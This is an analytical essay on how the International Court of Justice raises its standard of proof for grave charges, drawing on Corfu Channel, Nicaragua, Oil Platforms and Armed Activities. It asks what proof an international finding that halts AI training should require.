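# Standards of proof that rise with the gravity of the charge: the International Court of Justice and findings that would halt AI training

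## Standards of proof and the International Court of Justice

The standard of proof is how convinced a decision-maker must be before treating a disputed fact as established. Many legal systems set it higher for more serious matters. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that decides disputes between states, also requires stronger evidence when one state accuses another of something exceptionally grave, above all genocide. Lawyers have debated this practice mostly in connection with war and mass killing. The same issue arises for artificial intelligence, where an international rule might require a developer to stop training a system (training is the long computation that produces it) once the system becomes dangerous. Should a finding that stops AI training need more proof because it is grave, or less because it declares a danger rather than a crime?

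Much depends on what "grave" means here. Genocide is a grave accusation, and a state that loses such a case carries the stigma whatever the judges order it to do. A finding that an AI system is dangerous may have serious consequences for its developer, but it is a warning and accuses no one, so a rule made for accusations may not suit it.

### Standard and burden

Kinsch (2009), in *On the Uncertainties Surrounding the Standard of Proof in Proceedings Before International Courts and Tribunals*, takes his definition of the standard of proof from the English judge Lord Hoffmann, who called it "the degree of persuasion which the tribunal must feel" before deciding that something happened. The burden of proof, by contrast, determines which side loses if the evidence does not reach that standard.

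Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit because of a burn on the kitchen worktop, and the tenant says the burn was there when she moved in. There are no photographs. An arbiter hears them both and thinks it 70% likely that the tenant did it. If the landlord has the burden of proof and the standard is "more likely than not", he keeps the money. If the standard is near-certainty, say 95%, he loses on the same evidence. If the tenant has the burden instead and the standard stays at 95%, she has to make the arbiter almost sure that the burn was old. She can't do that, so the landlord keeps the money.

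The effect of the burden of proof depends on the standard of proof. If the threshold is just above 50%, the burden matters only when the arbiter finds both sides equally likely to be right. If it is 95%, the burden determines the outcome whenever the arbiter's belief is between 5% and 95%. Kinsch similarly observes that the choice of standard determines how much risk the party with the burden bears. Anyone who writes a very strict standard into a rule therefore has to think at least as hard about who must meet it.

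### The ladder, and inner conviction

Common-law countries such as England and the United States require stronger proof in some kinds of case than in others. Most civil cases are decided on the balance of probabilities, which Americans call preponderance of the evidence. A claimant meets this standard with any probability above 50%. Kinsch explains that the standard is this low because, in a civil case, a mistake in the claimant's favour is generally no worse than a mistake in the respondent's. In a criminal trial the accused may lose his liberty, so the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. That standard is harder to quantify. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, reports that people often assume 90 to 95%, and that some commentators go as high as 98%. American law also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing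 evidence", for civil claims such as fraud.

English judges have been less willing to add a higher standard of proof. In 2008 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, leaned towards a single civil standard, under which the judge bears in mind that some things are inherently less likely than others. New Zealand's Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way that year: the required probability stays the same, but a serious allegation tends to need stronger evidence to reach it. This approach is an alternative to a standard that rises with the gravity of the charge, though the two are easy to confuse. Because some grave allegations are not improbable, taking account of likelihood does not protect the accused in every grave case, as a higher standard would.

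Continental European systems start instead from the judge's state of mind. In France this is called *intime conviction*, or inner conviction. The French Code of Criminal Procedure requires jurors to search their consciences in silence and decide whether they are inwardly convinced, and it sets no percentage. Conviction matters in civil courts too. Kinsch writes that in France and Germany a civil claimant must in principle bring the judge to something like moral certainty, and that if doubt remains, the burden of proof decides who loses. Kinsch adds that inner conviction is not, strictly, a standard, because it frees the judge from technical rules about how much each kind of evidence counts but leaves open how sure the judge has to be.

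Scholars dispute how much these traditions differ in practice. Bills cites empirical research that found the difference in wording produced no significant difference in outcomes. Kinsch thinks the difference is real and objects to comparative lawyers who explain it away. Even if Bills is right about outcomes in national courts, an international court would still have difficulty borrowing a standard of proof from them. It can borrow a rule from national law when nearly all legal systems share it, but they agree on the standard of proof only for criminal trials.

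### The Court and its evidence

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) sits in The Hague and operates under a short Statute dating from 1945. It has fifteen judges, no two from the same country. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect them and aim to represent the world's principal legal systems, so the bench includes both judges trained in systems with graded standards of proof and judges trained in systems that rely on the judge's inner conviction.

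Only states, not companies or private persons, can sue or be sued at the Court. Even a state can be brought before it only with its consent, which it may give for a single dispute, through a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or in a standing declaration. The genocide cases came through a treaty, under Article IX of the Genocide Convention of 1948. Judges decide by majority, so a fact can count as proven while several of them remain unpersuaded. The judgment is final, and the loser can ask for revision only if a decisive new fact is discovered, within six months of finding it and ten years of the judgment. Tomka and Proulx (2015), in *The Evidentiary Practice of the World Court*, stress that the Court is a court of both first and last instance (Tomka was one of its judges and had been its president). In most national systems a higher court can catch at least some mistakes, but no court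 can correct this one's, which is one reason for its judges to be cautious about facts.

The judges also have to rely on the evidence the parties bring, because the Court has no investigators of its own. It may call on a state to produce a document, but if the state refuses, the Statute provides only that the Court shall take "formal note" of the refusal. It may also commission an inquiry or an expert opinion. Tomka and Proulx describe these powers as vast and say the Court has called for documents several times, but Bills finds it reluctant to use its fact-finding powers, even when a party asks. This reluctance matters most when the accused state holds the evidence.

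States may submit almost any evidence to the Court. In a fisheries dispute, Norway produced a model trawler, complete with its gear. The judges are free to decide how much weight to give each item. They consider whether the source is partisan, how the material was produced, and whether a witness saw the events or only heard about them. They give extra weight to a state's admissions against its own interest and little to hearsay.

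The Court's settled rule is that whoever alleges a fact must prove it, but it relaxes the rule when the other side holds the relevant documents. In 2010, in a case about a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled, it did not require Guinea to prove that officials had denied the man his procedural rights, since a public authority can normally document the procedures it followed. The Court refused to go further that year in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*. Argentina argued that its treaty with Uruguay took a precautionary approach, and that Uruguay should therefore have to show that its mill would not cause significant damage to the environment. The Court answered that precaution might help in interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Of these disputes, *Pulp Mills* is the closest to one over a dangerous technology. It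 implies that a treaty meant to make developers prove safety has to say so in its text, because the Court is unlikely to infer that burden.

The Statute contains almost nothing on the standard of proof. The closest provision is Article 53(2), which covers cases in which one party does not appear. Before deciding for the party that did appear, the Court must satisfy itself that the claim is "well founded in fact and law". In 1986, after the United States had withdrawn from a case brought by Nicaragua, the Court took this to require the same degree of certainty as in any other case, so far as circumstances allowed, but did not specify that degree. Kinsch agrees with an earlier objection by the legal scholar C. F. Amerasinghe that arguments from Article 53 are circular, because the article requires the judges to be satisfied and the question is how much evidence should satisfy them.

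Specialists disagree even about the Court's ordinary standard. Tomka and Proulx put it close to a preponderance of the evidence, while Bills sees signs of something nearer to clear and convincing evidence, though the Court has never formally adopted that standard. The Court has been more explicit about graver charges. In 1949 it wrote of "a charge of such exceptional gravity", and since 2007 it has required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide. Because the ordinary standard is disputed, it is unclear how much stricter the standard for grave charges is.

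The standards above apply to final judgments. The Court can also order provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights while a case is pending, and for those it needs only a prima facie case, one that looks sufficient at first sight. It can therefore act on an allegation of genocide, under the same treaty, well before anyone has proved it. In January 2024 it ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts in Gaza. Bills points out that news organisations reported the order as a ruling, although the Court had not yet decided whether any genocide had taken place.

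### States, individuals and genocide

When the ICJ rules against a state, it finds that the state has broken an obligation under international law, and it can order reparation. This is state responsibility, not criminal guilt. Other tribunals try individuals for crimes and require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The 1995 massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia led to both kinds of proceedings. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted several men of genocide there, but in 2007 the ICJ did not hold Serbia responsible for committing it. The BBC reported in a headline that the Court had cleared Serbia, and the UN's own news service wrote of an acquittal. Bills rightly objects to both descriptions, because the Court had found only that the evidence fell short of its standard, which does not show that the charge was false.

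Courts that judge states are divided over whether to use the criminal standard of proof, even though nobody's liberty is at stake. The European Court of Human Rights requires proof beyond reasonable doubt when someone accuses a state of torture, while insisting that it is not ruling on criminal guilt. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied a less strict standard in a 1988 case about a forced disappearance in Honduras, though it too wanted the standard to reflect the seriousness of the charge. Some lawyers argue that more serious charges call for a lower standard. Giovanni Bonello, a Maltese judge on the European Court, argued in dissent that for the worst abuses the priority should be "the highest level of protection, rather than the highest level of proof". Kinsch replies that a lower standard would compensate more victims (and some people who were not victims), but that a condemnation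 loses moral force when the judges themselves doubt that the abuse happened.

Genocide is an especially hard charge to prove because it has two parts. The first is acts of a listed kind, such as killing members of a group, seriously injuring them, or forcibly transferring their children to another group. The second is an intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. This intent separates genocide from other mass violence. Graves, hospital records and survivors can establish the acts, but there is rarely evidence of that sort for intent, so judges usually have to infer it from what people did.

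### Findings that would halt AI training

A conditional halt is a rule that AI training must stop once a decision-maker finds that a stated condition exists, for instance that a system has a dangerous capability. That formal finding is called the trigger finding. It concerns the system, and it can be correct even if the developer has obeyed every rule. A breach finding establishes that a state or developer broke an obligation, for instance by hiding a training run from inspectors. The same events could produce both findings, and either could lead to the computers being switched off. It is unconfirmed whether any treaty in force contains a conditional halt, so it is safest to treat the halt as a proposal whose standard of proof would still have to be written.

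A breach finding against a state looks much like the ICJ's usual findings, because it names a wrongdoer that may hold most of the evidence. A developer could not be a party before the Court, so a claim there would have to be brought against a state. The trigger finding is less similar. It condemns nobody, so Kinsch's worry about hollow condemnations hardly applies, and that favours a lower standard. But stopping training unnecessarily would still do harm, possibly a lot. Failing to prove the danger also would not establish that the system was safe, just as the 2007 judgment did not establish Serbia's innocence.

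## Corfu Channel (1949): a charge of exceptional gravity

The phrase "exceptional gravity" comes from *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the first case on the International Court of Justice's list. The Court had to decide how far Albania was responsible for mines laid in its waters, though nobody ever established who had laid them. The United Kingdom made three accusations, each less serious than the one before, and the Court upheld only the least serious.

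### The explosions

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north from the port of Corfu, through the strait between the Greek island and the Albanian coast. An Albanian shore battery had fired on two British cruisers there in May, and the Admiralty sent the October squadron partly to see whether Albania would fire again. Outside the Bay of Saranda the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. The other destroyer, *Volage*, took her in tow and also struck a mine, but still got her back to Corfu. Britain reported 44 dead and 42 injured.

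Three weeks later British minesweepers entered Albanian waters, against Albania's express wishes, and cut 22 moored mines from the channel. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before anyone removed it. The judges rejected this defence and held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but they still relied on the mines as evidence.

The Court first had to establish that this minefield caused the explosions. Albania suggested that the ships had hit drifting mines from old wartime fields, or that someone had laid the new field after 22 October. The Court appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, as experts. They concluded that the damage ruled out a floating mine and pointed to moored mines carrying about 600 pounds of explosive, the type the minesweepers had found. The Royal Navy had also swept the channel in 1944 and checked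 it again early in 1945. If the minefield had been laid after the explosions, at least two similar mines must have survived those sweeps, and both ships must have hit them at almost the same spot. The Court called this "too improbable to be accepted".

### Who laid the mines

Britain's gravest accusation was that Albania had laid the mines itself. Albania answered that it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. Britain kept the accusation in its final submissions but offered no evidence for it, and the judges gave it no further attention.

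Britain put most of its effort into a claim of connivance. It said two Yugoslav warships, the *Mljet* and the *Meljine*, had laid the mines a few days before the explosions, and that Albania had either asked for this or accepted it. The main witness was Karel Kovacic, a lieutenant-commander who had deserted from the Yugoslav navy. He testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the two ships at the Yugoslav port of Šibenik, and that the ships had left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions.

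Two of the experts went to Šibenik to check his account. They took a launch past the cove at the hour he had given and found that he could have seen men loading mines. They also climbed to the terrace where he said he had seen the ships again at dusk. Hills blocked the view, and when a ship of the same class changed berths for them, they could see only the smoke from its funnel.

Without deciding whether Kovacic was telling the truth, the Court held that what he claimed to have seen was not "decisive legal proof" that these ships had laid mines off Saranda. To prove that, Britain relied on what other people had told him. Krylov (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov*, called this evidence "hearsay in the second degree": an officer whom Kovacic refused to name had said that the mines were in Albanian waters, and that officer had only heard it from another. The majority considered such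 statements "allegations falling short of conclusive evidence". They said that a "charge of such exceptional gravity" called for a "degree of certainty" that Britain's evidence did not provide.

The Court also found Britain's circumstantial evidence insufficient. Britain argued that Yugoslavia was the only country in the region with mines of this German type, and that it had signed a treaty of friendship and mutual assistance with Albania in July 1946. The Court found no legal proof that Yugoslavia had any such mines, and held that a treaty, however close the alliance, did not show that the allies had taken part in a crime.

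The judges cited no earlier case for their remark about gravity, and did not say why gravity should matter or what degree of certainty would have been enough. Perhaps they were wary of condemning Yugoslavia, which was not a party to the case. The remark may not have decided the claim. At its strongest, Kovacic's evidence put two ships carrying mines in a Yugoslav port about four days before the explosions, and a court asking only what was more likely than not could well have rejected the claim too. Later judges nevertheless built on the passage, above all in the genocide case against Serbia in 2007.

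### What Albania knew

Britain's remaining claim was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania knowing. Albania held most of the evidence for this, and the International Court of Justice had to decide what difference that made. It refused to presume that a state knows of every unlawful act in its territory. Control of the territory, by itself, "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof". But other states may ask for an explanation, and the state concerned cannot simply reply that it knows nothing.

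A state's exclusive control of its territory affects how another state may prove a case against it. A victim state that cannot enter the territory often cannot get direct proof, so the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The Court said such evidence has special weight when linked facts lead logically to a single conclusion, but the inferences must "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

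Britain could therefore rely on evidence that was less direct, but it still had to make the judges sure. Similarly, an arbiter in a deposit dispute might let a landlord rely on what the neighbours heard through the wall, because the landlord had no right to enter and check. The arbiter might still require near-certainty before letting the landlord keep the money.

The Court used "reasonable doubt", a term from criminal trials, for the mildest of Britain's accusations, that Albania knew about the mines. This makes it harder to cite the case for a standard that rises with the gravity of the charge, because if knowledge already had to be beyond reasonable doubt, there was little room for a stricter standard for connivance. The judges may have applied the same strict standard to both claims and found Britain's evidence good enough for only one. Or they may have thought that knowing about the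 mines and keeping quiet was itself very grave.

The Court began with Albania's conduct. From May 1946 Albania had watched the strait closely, demanded that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and sometimes opened fire. In the two weeks before the explosions, the look-out posts had to report every movement to the officer in charge of the coastal defences. Both sides agreed that the minefield was recent, so whoever laid it had done so during this watch. After the British sweep, Albania protested twice to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the minefield, which was a serious violation of its sovereignty if it had not consented. It also did not open an inquiry, whereas Greece had opened one at once. The Court thought this was hard to reconcile with ignorance of the mines, and was what one might expect from a government that knew about them and wanted the circumstances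 to stay secret.

Britain also withheld evidence, but this did less harm to its case. When the Court considered Albania's claim against Britain over the October voyage, it asked for the squadron's orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal that the events themselves did not support.

The other evidence was about what people on the coast could have seen. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area. In their first report, written in The Hague, the experts said that the Albanians must have noticed the operation in daylight. They were less definite about the night, so the Court sent them to Saranda to find out what could be seen then.

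On 28 January 1949, a clear, moonless night, one expert sailed a 27-metre motor ship with its lights out along the line of the eastern row of mines. The other waited with experts from both sides at St George's Monastery, where Albania had a look-out post. They heard the engine at 1,800 metres. They glimpsed the ship at 670 metres before trees hid it, saw it clearly at 800 metres, and kept it in sight until it was about 1,900 metres away. The ship had no funnel or wheelhouse and was very low in the water, so a real minelayer should have been easier to spot.

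The experts called it "indisputable" that coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if normal look-outs were kept at the monastery, Cape Kiephali and Denta Point, each post had binoculars, and the weather was normal. They later defined normal weather as 20 miles' visibility, three or four tenths cloud, no rain or fog and a slight easterly breeze. The Court did not find it proven that Denta Point had a post in 1946. It relied on the other two posts and concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

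The experts' last answers, given four days after their second report, left a gap in this reasoning. If the minelayers had come from the south, laid the mines from north to south, and returned south, look-outs at Cape Kiephali would not have seen them and look-outs at the monastery might not have. Only a look-out at Denta Point would have been certain to notice them. The majority did not discuss this route. The evidence on visibility alone seems to leave room for reasonable doubt, so the finding depends heavily on how the judges interpreted Albania's conduct.

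### The judges who disagreed

The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Sixteen judges sat because Albania had used its right to appoint an extra judge. Judges Zoričić, Krylov and Badawi Pasha voted against because they thought it unproven that Albania knew about the mines.

Zoričić pointed out in a declaration attached to the judgment that nobody knew when the mines were laid or what the weather was like at the time. The monastery was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine and Cape Kiephali was several kilometres away, so look-outs at either place might have seen ships go by without realising that they were laying mines. Albania's government was also new and had no experience of international affairs, which could explain its odd diplomacy.

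Krylov objected to the night test because the observers knew when the boat had left harbour and were waiting for it, in calm weather and under a clear sky. He doubted that circumstantial evidence of this sort could ever be enough when a state's honour was at stake. "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities", he wrote, and asked for "clear and indisputable" facts. This standard looks stricter than the majority's and would make it very hard to prove anything against a state that controls the evidence.

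Badawi Pasha (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha*, criticized the move from alleging connivance to alleging knowledge, since Britain had used largely the same facts for both. Its counsel eventually admitted that the coastguards might have seen and heard nothing, and that Albania might have known only because it had planned the minelaying with Yugoslavia. The Court had found no proof of such a plan. Badawi Pasha asked how evidence too weak to prove the plan could prove the knowledge that supposedly followed from it.

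A judge can be surer that Albania knew than of how it knew. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that Albania plotted with Yugoslavia, and 35% likely that there was no plot but Albania's coastguards saw the ships and the government kept quiet. She can then be 95% sure that Albania knew. This works only if the coastguards' having seen the ships is a serious possibility, and Badawi Pasha's other criticisms concern that possibility. He noted that the experts' certainty depended on conditions no one had proved, and that October weather in the strait was often far from normal. He also distrusted inferences from behaviour after the event. An innocent person can act suspiciously out of awkwardness or indignation, and a government's conduct may reflect internal compromises or foreign advice that outsiders cannot see. He had a "strong suspicion" that Albania knew, but did not consider that proof.

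Bohuslav Ečer, the judge Albania had chosen, added another possibility in his dissent (1949). He wrote that whoever laid the mines also wished to strike at Albania. Such a person would have had good reason to hide from the Albanian coastguards.

### The duty to warn

Once the majority had found that Albania knew of the mines, little of the law was in dispute. Albania's counsel had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had learned of them in time to warn shipping. The Court held that Albania had been obliged to announce the minefield to shipping in general and to warn the approaching warships. The Hague Convention on mines applied only in wartime, so the judges derived these duties from general principles. They named the freedom of maritime communication, a state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights, and "elementary considerations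 of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war".

The Court did not determine when Albania had learned of the mines. It assumed the latest possible date, the night before the explosions, and conceded that a general announcement might then have been impossible. But the monastery post reported the British ships at about 13:00, and the *Saumarez* struck a mine shortly before 15:00. In those almost two hours, the Albanian authorities did not try to warn the ships. Krylov replied that the coastguards had neither the time nor the equipment to do so. The majority held Albania responsible for these "grave omissions" and left the amount of compensation, for which Britain sought £875,000, to later proceedings.

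A warning of this kind accuses no one, and a mistaken one would probably have sent the squadron on a detour. Britain still had to leave no reasonable doubt that Albania knew of the mines, because the Court was deciding whether Albania had done wrong. The Court did not have to decide the separate question of how sure a coastguard must be before he raises the alarm, since it had found that Albania knew. A look-out who hears engines and splashing in the dark, and thinks it only fairly likely that someone is laying mines, has good reason to signal the next ship. A finding that halts AI training may be more like his decision than like the Court's.

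## Nicaragua, Oil Platforms and Armed Activities: serious charges without a stated standard

After *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice decided three disputes in which states accused each other of using armed force. The accusations were about as serious as Britain's had been, but the Court did not repeat its remark about charges of exceptional gravity. It described the proof it wanted in varying terms, such as "convincing", "sufficient" and "conclusive", and never said how sure it had to be of a fact.

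### Nicaragua v United States (1986)

Nicaragua accused the United States of mining its harbours, attacking its ports and oil installations, and arming and directing the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The United States said it was defending El Salvador, where it accused Nicaragua of arming rebels. It then withdrew from the case, so the judges had to assess the evidence without its help. They wrote that the facts behind a claim needed "convincing evidence", so far as the nature of the case allowed.

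The Court did not explain how convincing the evidence had to be, and elsewhere in the Nicaragua judgment it simply called evidence "insufficient", for instance to show that the contras depended completely on American aid or that Nicaragua's government was responsible for the weapons reaching El Salvador. Farnelli (2022) points out in *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* that the parties can learn from a word like "sufficient" whether their evidence reached the threshold, but not where the threshold was.

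The Court gave more guidance about which sources it trusted. When ministers testified, it relied mainly on what they said against their governments' interests. A minister has good reason to exaggerate his government's case but little reason to invent something that damages it. The Court also warned that many reports of the same event may come from one source, in which case they are no stronger as evidence than that source alone.

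None of this settles the standard of proof. If a minister's admission takes a judge from 60% sure of a fact to 90% sure, she still has to know whether 90% is enough to find it proved.

### Oil Platforms (2003)

In October 1987 and April 1988, late in the Iran–Iraq war, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty that protected freedom of commerce between the two countries. The United States admitted the attacks but relied on the treaty's exception for measures necessary to protect essential security interests. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) held that this exception could cover the attacks only if they were lawful self-defence. The United States therefore had to prove that Iran had made an armed attack on it, even though Iran had brought the case.

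The United States relied most heavily on a missile strike on the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The missile hit the ship in Kuwaiti waters on 16 October 1987 and injured six of its crew. The United States said Iran had fired the missile from the Fao peninsula, which Iran had captured from Iraq the year before. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired it to draw other countries into the war.

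The United States had no fragments of the missile. It had satellite and aerial pictures of alleged launch sites, but the Court did not find the satellite images clear enough, even with experts to interpret them. It also had an expert's statement about fragments of other missiles from similar incidents that year. The Court called the evidence about the other missiles "suggestive, but no more".

A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen the missile fly overhead, but he gave his statement ten years after the attack and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. He had signed the statement in English and Arabic, and only the English version gave the missile's direction. The Court decided it could not rely on him.

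The United States also pointed out that Iran's president had threatened to attack it three months earlier, and that several shipping and defence publications had blamed Iran. The judges replied that the threat did not show who had carried out the later attack. They did not know where the publications got their information, and they repeated the warning from *Nicaragua* about reports that share a single source.

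The Court rejected the claim and remarked that it did not have to attribute the missile to Iran or Iraq "on the basis of a balance of evidence". The judges may have meant only that they did not need to decide who fired it, since the United States would lose if it failed to prove its case against Iran. Or they may have meant that showing Iran was the more likely culprit would not have been enough. A judge who thought it 60% likely that Iran fired the missile and 40% likely that Iraq did would find for the United States on the balance of probabilities, but against it on any much stricter standard.

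The evidence about a mine was stronger. On 14 April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck one in the central Gulf, injuring ten sailors. Belgian, Dutch and American teams then found moored mines in the same area. Their serial numbers matched those of other Iranian mines, in particular mines aboard the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian vessel that American forces had boarded the year before. Iran admitted that the ship had been carrying mines but denied that it had been laying them.

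In 2003 the International Court of Justice replied that both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time. It called the serial numbers "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and gave no further explanation. It did not say how likely it thought it was that Iraq had laid a mine among Iranian ones. In 1949 the Court had inferred which mines hit the British destroyers from those that sweepers found nearby, because it considered the alternative too improbable.

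Perhaps the Court did not examine this closely because it would not have changed the result. The Court also held that attacking the platforms was not a necessary response to either incident. The April attack was part of a larger operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates, and the Court thought that operation disproportionate to the mining of one ship that had not sunk. The United States would therefore have had no justification even if it had proved that Iran laid the mine. Iran's claim also failed, because the Court found that the attacks had not infringed freedom of commerce between the two countries.

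### Armed Activities (2005 and 2022)

The Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of invading its territory in 1998, supporting rebels there, killing civilians and looting. Uganda counter-claimed that Congo had supported rebels against it and mistreated its diplomats. In 2005 the Court upheld most of Congo's case and Uganda's counter-claim about the diplomats.

In *Armed Activities*, the Court wanted weighty and convincing evidence, but it also described evidence as "credible" or "conclusive". Farnelli finds that it used "convincing" and "credible" as synonyms in discussing looting. James Kateka, the judge Uganda appointed, objected in his dissent that the accusations were exceptionally grave and that the Court should have applied the high standard from *Corfu Channel*.

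In *Armed Activities*, as in *Nicaragua*, the Court said more about its sources than about its standard of proof. It relied heavily on a Ugandan judicial commission that had questioned people involved in exploiting Congo's resources. Uganda could hardly dismiss its own commission's findings as biased in Congo's favor.

Congo and Uganda could not agree on compensation, so the Court set it in 2022. It said that proof of damage called for more flexibility than proof of responsibility, because much of the evidence had been destroyed or become inaccessible during the war and the years since. Congo claimed 180,000 civilian deaths. The judges thought the evidence suggested that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000, and they did not require a precise number. Congo had asked for more than 11 billion dollars in total, and the Court awarded 325 million, in lump sums for broad categories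 of damage.

In Ituri, a district that Uganda had occupied, the Court also reversed the burden of proof. Uganda had to show that a particular injury there had not been caused by its failure to keep order as the occupying power. The Court relaxed its requirements for proof in these ways only after it had found Uganda responsible in 2005, under a standard it did not state. A mistake about the number of deaths could make Uganda pay too much or too little, but it would not hold a state responsible for something it had not done.

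### The complaint that nobody knows the standard

The best-known criticism comes from Rosalyn Higgins, a British judge who voted with the majority in *Oil Platforms*. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003), she wrote that the Court had told the United States it bore the burden of proof but not what standard its evidence had to meet. She could not tell whether the Court objected to indirect evidence as such, or accepted it but required it to leave no room for reasonable doubt, as in *Corfu Channel*.

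Higgins also thought the Court had treated the evidence unevenly. It discussed the missile and all the uncertainties at length, but dealt with the evidence about mines in a single paragraph. She considered the mine evidence "on any test rather weighty" and noted that it all supported the same conclusion. The United States had also submitted extensive material on the military use of the platforms, some of it neutral and some partisan, some direct and some second-hand. The Court wrote that it was "not sufficiently convinced", without separating the reliable evidence from the unreliable. Higgins objected that nobody could tell whether the Court's conclusions were right, though she did not claim that any of them was wrong.

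Higgins accepted as generally agreed that the standard of proof rises with the gravity of the charge, but she thought this told the parties little about what would satisfy the Court. She wanted the Court to say what standard it required for what sorts of facts. If it would not set a general standard, she thought it should at least have chosen and stated one for this case. She pointed out that other tribunals had discussed the matter in detail, including the commission that dealt with claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia.

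Judges Buergenthal and Owada objected mainly to other parts of the judgment. Buergenthal argued that the Court had no jurisdiction to rule on the security exception once it had found no breach of the treaty (*Separate Opinion of Judge Buergenthal*, 2003). Owada also saw no need to examine the exception (*Separate Opinion of Judge Owada*, 2003). Both would have allowed some room for a state's reasonable judgement about what its security required, whereas the majority applied a strict and objective test.

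This disagreement affects what a state has to prove. Under a reasonableness test, a government can be in the right if it judged the situation sensibly at the time, even if a court with years to investigate would disagree. The same choice would arise for a conditional halt to AI training. A treaty could require an inspector to be right that an AI system is dangerous, or only to have had good grounds for thinking so when she ordered training to stop.

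An unstated standard makes it hard for the parties to plan. A government may be reluctant to release its sharpest satellite pictures because they would reveal how good its satellites are. It can't weigh that risk properly without some idea of how much proof the judges want. An inspectorate that might have to prove that a training run was dangerous would have a similar problem, because it would have to decide which records to demand while the developer still had them.

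Without a stated standard, the result is also hard to check. Suppose a reader thinks the serial numbers made it 85% likely that Iran laid the mine. She can say the Court weighed the evidence badly if its standard was the balance of probabilities, but its decision was correct if the standard was near-certainty. The Court's phrase "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" fits either standard. The problem is worse because the Court's judgments cannot be appealed, so public criticism is almost the only check on its factual mistakes.

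Later cases did not settle the matter. In *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, Green (2009) thought that a close reading of *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* showed an implicit standard for self-defence developing, but that the position was unclear again after the 2005 judgment on Congo and Uganda.

### Fewer standards than phrases

Farnelli, of the University of Bologna, replies to Higgins that the Court applies standards of proof more consistently than its wording suggests. He thinks it first asks whether the other side has produced evidence against a fact. If not, it generally treats the fact as established. For example, it accepted that Uganda had exercised authority in Ituri because Uganda did not challenge Congo's evidence. When the evidence conflicts, the Court requires something like clear and convincing evidence for ordinary claims,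 and something like proof beyond reasonable doubt for charges of exceptional gravity.

In his view the Court drops the lenient rule when a state stays away from the proceedings, as the United States did in *Nicaragua*. A state that leaves evidence unanswered has arguably accepted it, but not if the state was absent and so had no chance to answer.

Farnelli treats the phrases as synonyms mainly because the Court switches between them when dealing with the same kind of question. In boundary disputes, for instance, it has described evidence as showing a line "in all probability", "clearly" or in a "convincing" manner. In its 1992 judgment in a case between El Salvador and Honduras, it used "a high degree of probabilities", "a balance of probabilities" and "convincing". Farnelli concludes that judges who mix phrases so freely probably don't intend a different standard each time.

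That seems right, but it doesn't show which standard the judges intend. If the Court uses "a balance of probabilities" and "convincing" interchangeably, the ordinary standard could be either the lower or the higher one. A critic could also take the same examples as evidence that the judges had not settled on any threshold.

The three cases about force also fit Farnelli's scheme poorly. He suggests that a charge is exceptionally grave if it accuses a state of breaking one of the most fundamental rules of international law, which no treaty can override. The ban on aggressive force is usually counted among these rules, and the Court first spoke of exceptional gravity in response to an accusation of using force. Yet on his own reading, the Court applied a lower standard in *Nicaragua*, *Oil Platforms* and *Armed Activities*. He considers whether it saw the attacks on merchant ships as too minor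 to count, but admits that this would not explain the mine that hit a warship. He calls the pattern a "degree of consistency in the inconsistency" and accepts that the Court still has to define which charges are exceptionally grave.

Farnelli also argues that flexibility suits a court that draws on several legal traditions. In 1926 the record of the Court's predecessor described that court's rules as a middle course between common law and civil law. Manfred Lachs, a former president of the Court, warned that overly detailed rules could hinder justice. Farnelli adds that states rarely contest the Court's findings of fact. Even when the United States rejected the *Nicaragua* judgment, it disputed the law rather than the facts.

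Vague wording also has a practical advantage. A judge who thinks in percentages and a judge who relies on her inner conviction can both sign a judgment that calls the evidence insufficient, though they might never agree on a sentence explaining why. But this doesn't fully answer Higgins, who would have let the Court choose a different standard for each case as long as it announced its choice. The Court could keep that flexibility without leaving the parties to guess the standard.

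### Counting the Court's words

Bills measured how often the Court leaves its standard unstated. She manually searched each contentious case on its website up to 25 June 2025 for mentions of evidence or proof and for words such as "sufficient", "convincing" and "persuasive". She left out advisory opinions, which seldom mention a threshold and follow a different procedure. Of 147 contentious cases, 75 had a judgment on the merits, and she sorted these by what the Court wrote about the standard of proof.

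The Court referred explicitly to a defined standard in only 4 of the 75, all about grave violations. In 5 it gave a reason for the threshold it used. In 41 it used looser expressions, most often that evidence was or was not "sufficient". Bills found no discernible reference to a standard in 31. The categories overlap, so the numbers add up to more than 75.

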